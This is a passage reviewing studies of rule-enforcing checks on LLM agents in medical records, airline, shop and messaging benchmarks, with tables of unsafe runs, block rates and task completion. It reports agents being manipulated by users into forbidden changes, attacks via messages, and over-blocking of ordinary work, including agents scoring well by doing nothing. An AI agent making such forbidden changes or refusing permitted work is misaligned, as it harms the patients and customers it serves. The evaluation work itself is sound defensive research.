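In the third study, Hong and colleagues ran agents with and without the rules. On MedAgentBench, GPT-5 attempted 300 ordinary tasks in three setups. In the first, it wrote its own web requests to the record system. In the second, it had eight typed tools, one for each kind of request. The third added rules to those tools. GPT-5 also attempted 50 tasks in which the user tried to manipulate it into breaking a rule. The prompt always included the written policy.

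| Setup | Unsafe runs | Runs that couldn't be classified | Ordinary tasks completed | Unsafe runs with a manipulative user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw web requests | 39.0% | 9.7% | 64% | 78% |
| Typed tools | 23.0% | 0.3% | 59% | 62% |
| Typed tools with rules | 0% | 0% | 67% | 0% |

The typed tools cut unsafe runs from 39% to 23% without blocking anything on policy grounds. This supports giving agents narrower tools, although the agents completed slightly fewer tasks with them.

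The figures for unsafe runs include runs with forbidden actions and runs where the model couldn't supply information that a rule needed. Some rules needed an argument that the agent's tools didn't have, such as the user's identity. For these, Hong and colleagues paused the run, asked the model to repeat its call with the extra argument, and then resumed the original run.

The third setup's 0% rate of unsafe runs follows from its design and was not measured. Hong and colleagues defined an unsafe run as one that breaks a rule they had implemented, and the third setup refuses every call that breaks one. They state that the result holds "by construction" and counted violations only in the other two setups.

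The researchers implemented rules for 23 of the 34 enforceable medical requirements. The benchmark already enforced one, and the other ten needed medical knowledge that the researchers didn't have, such as the right dosage units for each drug. Without a rule for units, an order for 10 grams instead of 10 milligrams could count as safe. The 23 rules cover 40% of the policy's 57 requirements.

A test is more informative if it counts violations with a different set of rules from the one being enforced. Yu and colleagues enforced rules that a model had extracted from the policies of an airline and a shop, then counted violations using rules written by people. The share of changes that broke a human-written rule fell from 66.3% to 2.6% for the airline and from 30.8% to 6.9% for the shop. Of the 40 remaining violations at the shop, 21 broke two parts of the policy that the enforced rules didn't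 cover, so a count based only on the enforced rules would have missed them.

Even this measure depends on how the tester reads the policy. The airline requires the customer to confirm a change before the agent makes it. If one "yes" can cover several changes the agent announced together, the rate without enforcement is 36.8% instead of 66.3%. A clinic should settle such questions before it starts counting.

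### Rules that a model wrote in Cedar

Mondl and colleagues, whose Cedar rules had the gaps described earlier, wanted to avoid writing rules by hand. Their system works in four steps:

1. A program turns the definitions of the agent's tools into a schema for the rules.
2. A language model, Gemini 3 Pro, drafts rules from the schema, the agent's instructions and the written policy.
3. Ordinary software looks for syntax errors, mismatches with the schema, contradictions and rules that have no effect. It returns any errors to the model, up to three times.
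4. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, judges whether the rules match the meaning of the policy and sends its criticism back for another draft.

The third step can prove that a rule is valid Cedar, but checking that the rule means the same as the policy relies on a model's judgment.

Mondl and colleagues used the policy that Hong and colleagues had created for MedAgentBench. They also had Claude Opus 4.7 copy further rules from the code of Hong and colleagues' tools, because nobody could derive those rules from the policy text. They then replayed recorded runs from the three setups and counted a run as blocked if the rules refused any of its calls:

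| Recorded runs | All runs blocked | Runs with an attempted write | Of those, blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, raw web requests | 91 of 300 (30%) | 89 | 89 (100%) |
| Ordinary, typed tools | 173 of 300 (58%) | 84 | 79 (94%) |
| Ordinary, typed tools with rules | 167 of 300 (56%) | 86 | 85 (99%) |
| Manipulative user, raw web requests | 36 of 50 (72%) | 34 | 34 (100%) |
| Manipulative user, typed tools | 41 of 50 (82%) | 33 | 33 (100%) |
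| Manipulative user, typed tools with rules | 42 of 49 (86%) | 32 | 32 (100%) |

The near-perfect scores in the last column overstate the protection, because the rules blocked ordinary work almost as often as manipulated work. A rule that refused every write would have scored 100% in all six rows. The two rules that fired most, 416 times each, refuse any write unless the agent has restated the patient's identity and the user has then confirmed it. The recorded runs didn't include that exchange, so the rules refused correct orders along with wrong ones.

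The block rate therefore isn't a safety score. It also isn't a false block rate, because a live agent could ask for confirmation and resubmit the order. Mondl and colleagues set out to measure how much of the policy their rules covered and didn't test whether agents could still do their work.

With raw web requests, their block rates are lower than Hong and colleagues' rates of unsafe runs, at 30% against 39% for ordinary tasks and 72% against 78% for manipulative users, although they describe their rates as consistently higher and attribute this to wider coverage. The block rate for ordinary tasks rose from 30% to 58% when agents had typed tools, but this doesn't mean that those agents were less safe. By subtraction, 94 of the 173 blocked runs with typed tools never attempted a write, compared with 2 of the 91 with raw requests. Several rules about reading data apply only to tools with certain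 names, so they probably didn't match the raw requests.

Mondl and colleagues write that their rules cover more of the policy than the 23 that Hong and colleagues implemented, but they don't count the requirements covered. Their published files contain 39 rules that forbid something, of which 19 cite the written policy and 20 cite the code of Hong and colleagues' tools. One requirement can need several rules, and one rule can cover several requirements, so comparing 19 or 39 directly with 23 doesn't show who covered more of the policy.

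To measure safety with recorded runs, someone must label each attempted write as permitted or forbidden without seeing the checker's decision. A language model may not be reliable enough for this. Yu and colleagues had a model label 160 changes, and its labels matched their hand-written rules only about half the time. In 30 of the 77 disagreements over clauses the rules covered, the records showed the model had the facts wrong. The people responsible for the records should therefore label at least a sample themselves.

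### Do the checks make agents less useful?

Hong and colleagues conclude that their rules don't reduce usefulness and often increase it. Their results support the first claim better than the second. Task completion rose in every comparison, but on τ²-bench the gains could be due to chance. On MedAgentBench, the gain over typed tools (59% to 67%) was statistically significant, but the gain over raw web requests (64% to 67%) was not. They tested few models and ran each setup only once or a few times, because a single run of a benchmark cost about $80.

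Other studies found anything from a clear gain to a near-total loss:

| Study | Ordinary tasks | Completed without checks | Completed with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | Voice assistant in a car | 59% | 72% |
| Reddy and colleagues | Airline | 29.6% | 42.0% |
| Yu and colleagues | Airline | 39.2% | 47.6% |
| Yu and colleagues | Shop | 52.4% | 50.2% |
| Yu and colleagues | Office email and files | 87.5% | 65.0% |
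| Yu and colleagues | Slack messages | 90.5% | 14.3% |

The gains came from systems that would otherwise have accepted forbidden changes. The airline software in τ²-bench carries out any well-formed request, so an agent can cancel a ticket that the policy doesn't allow it to cancel. The run then fails because the final database is wrong. Reddy and colleagues found that 78% of the failures they observed were of this kind, with no error message. A check refuses the forbidden change, and the agent can try something else. The benchmark's shop software already refuses many forbidden changes. When Reddy and colleagues added checks there, the completion rate fell from 62.5% to 57.8%, a difference that could be due to chance.

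The large losses came from a rule that let agents write only to people, channels and addresses that the user had named, which Yu and colleagues applied to Slack, email and files. The rule stopped nearly all attacks, but many legitimate tasks require the agent to find the recipient by reading a message. Yu and colleagues also reran Progent with an open-weight model on 16 banking tasks, and completion fell from 79.2% to 62.5%, a much larger drop than Progent's developers had found.

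The check that compares a new phone number with the patient's message could cause the same problem. It suits a front desk where patients type their own details, but it would reject a correct number that the agent took from a referral letter, unless the clinic also accepted the letter as a source.

Agents complete fewer tasks when they lack a permission the tasks require. In *LEANGUARD*, Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) gave agents permission to read but not to write in seven kinds of work, and completion of ordinary tasks fell from 53.1% to 12.5%. In telecom, where the tasks rarely needed a write, completion stayed at about 75%.

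The wording of refusals also matters. In a separate test on τ²-bench, agents completed 72.7% of tasks without checks. They completed 68.9% when the checks reported only that a call hadn't run, and 70.9% when the refusal also named the broken rule and gave a hint. The difference between 70.9% and 72.7% could be chance. The explanations also cut the number of blocked calls from 983 to 719, because agents repeated the same mistake less often.

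Restrictions can also make work slower and more expensive without making it impossible. *Permission Denied* (2026) reports results for coding agents on 82 tasks that remained solvable under a strict security policy. GPT-5.6 Terra's success rate fell from 77.2% to 67.5%, and its cost rose from $22.74 to $28.09. The success rate of the stronger GPT-5.6 Sol fell by only about three percentage points, but its cost rose by about a quarter.

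Completion rates can also include runs that made forbidden changes. Of the 239 shop runs that passed with checks turned off, 52 included at least one change that broke the policy. Yu and colleagues also count safe completions, which are runs that finish the task without breaking a hand-written rule. With checks, the shop agents' safe completion rate rose from 41.0% to 47.8%, although their ordinary completion rate fell slightly. The improvement shrinks to less than one percentage point if a single confirmation can cover several changes.

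A clinic can use the same measure on its own test system by giving the agent ordinary requests, with and without the allowlist, and comparing the complete records afterwards. It should also count the edits the agent saves. In Yu and colleagues' airline test, agents saved 116 changes with the checks and 353 without them. An agent can score well on a benchmark by doing nothing when many of the benchmark's customers ask for something the policy forbids, but most patients who call a front desk ask for something the clinic wants to do.

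The comparison needs several hundred requests to detect a moderate loss. On 50 airline tasks, GPT-4o's completion rate rose from 36% to 48% with Hong and colleagues' rules, and even that difference was not statistically significant.
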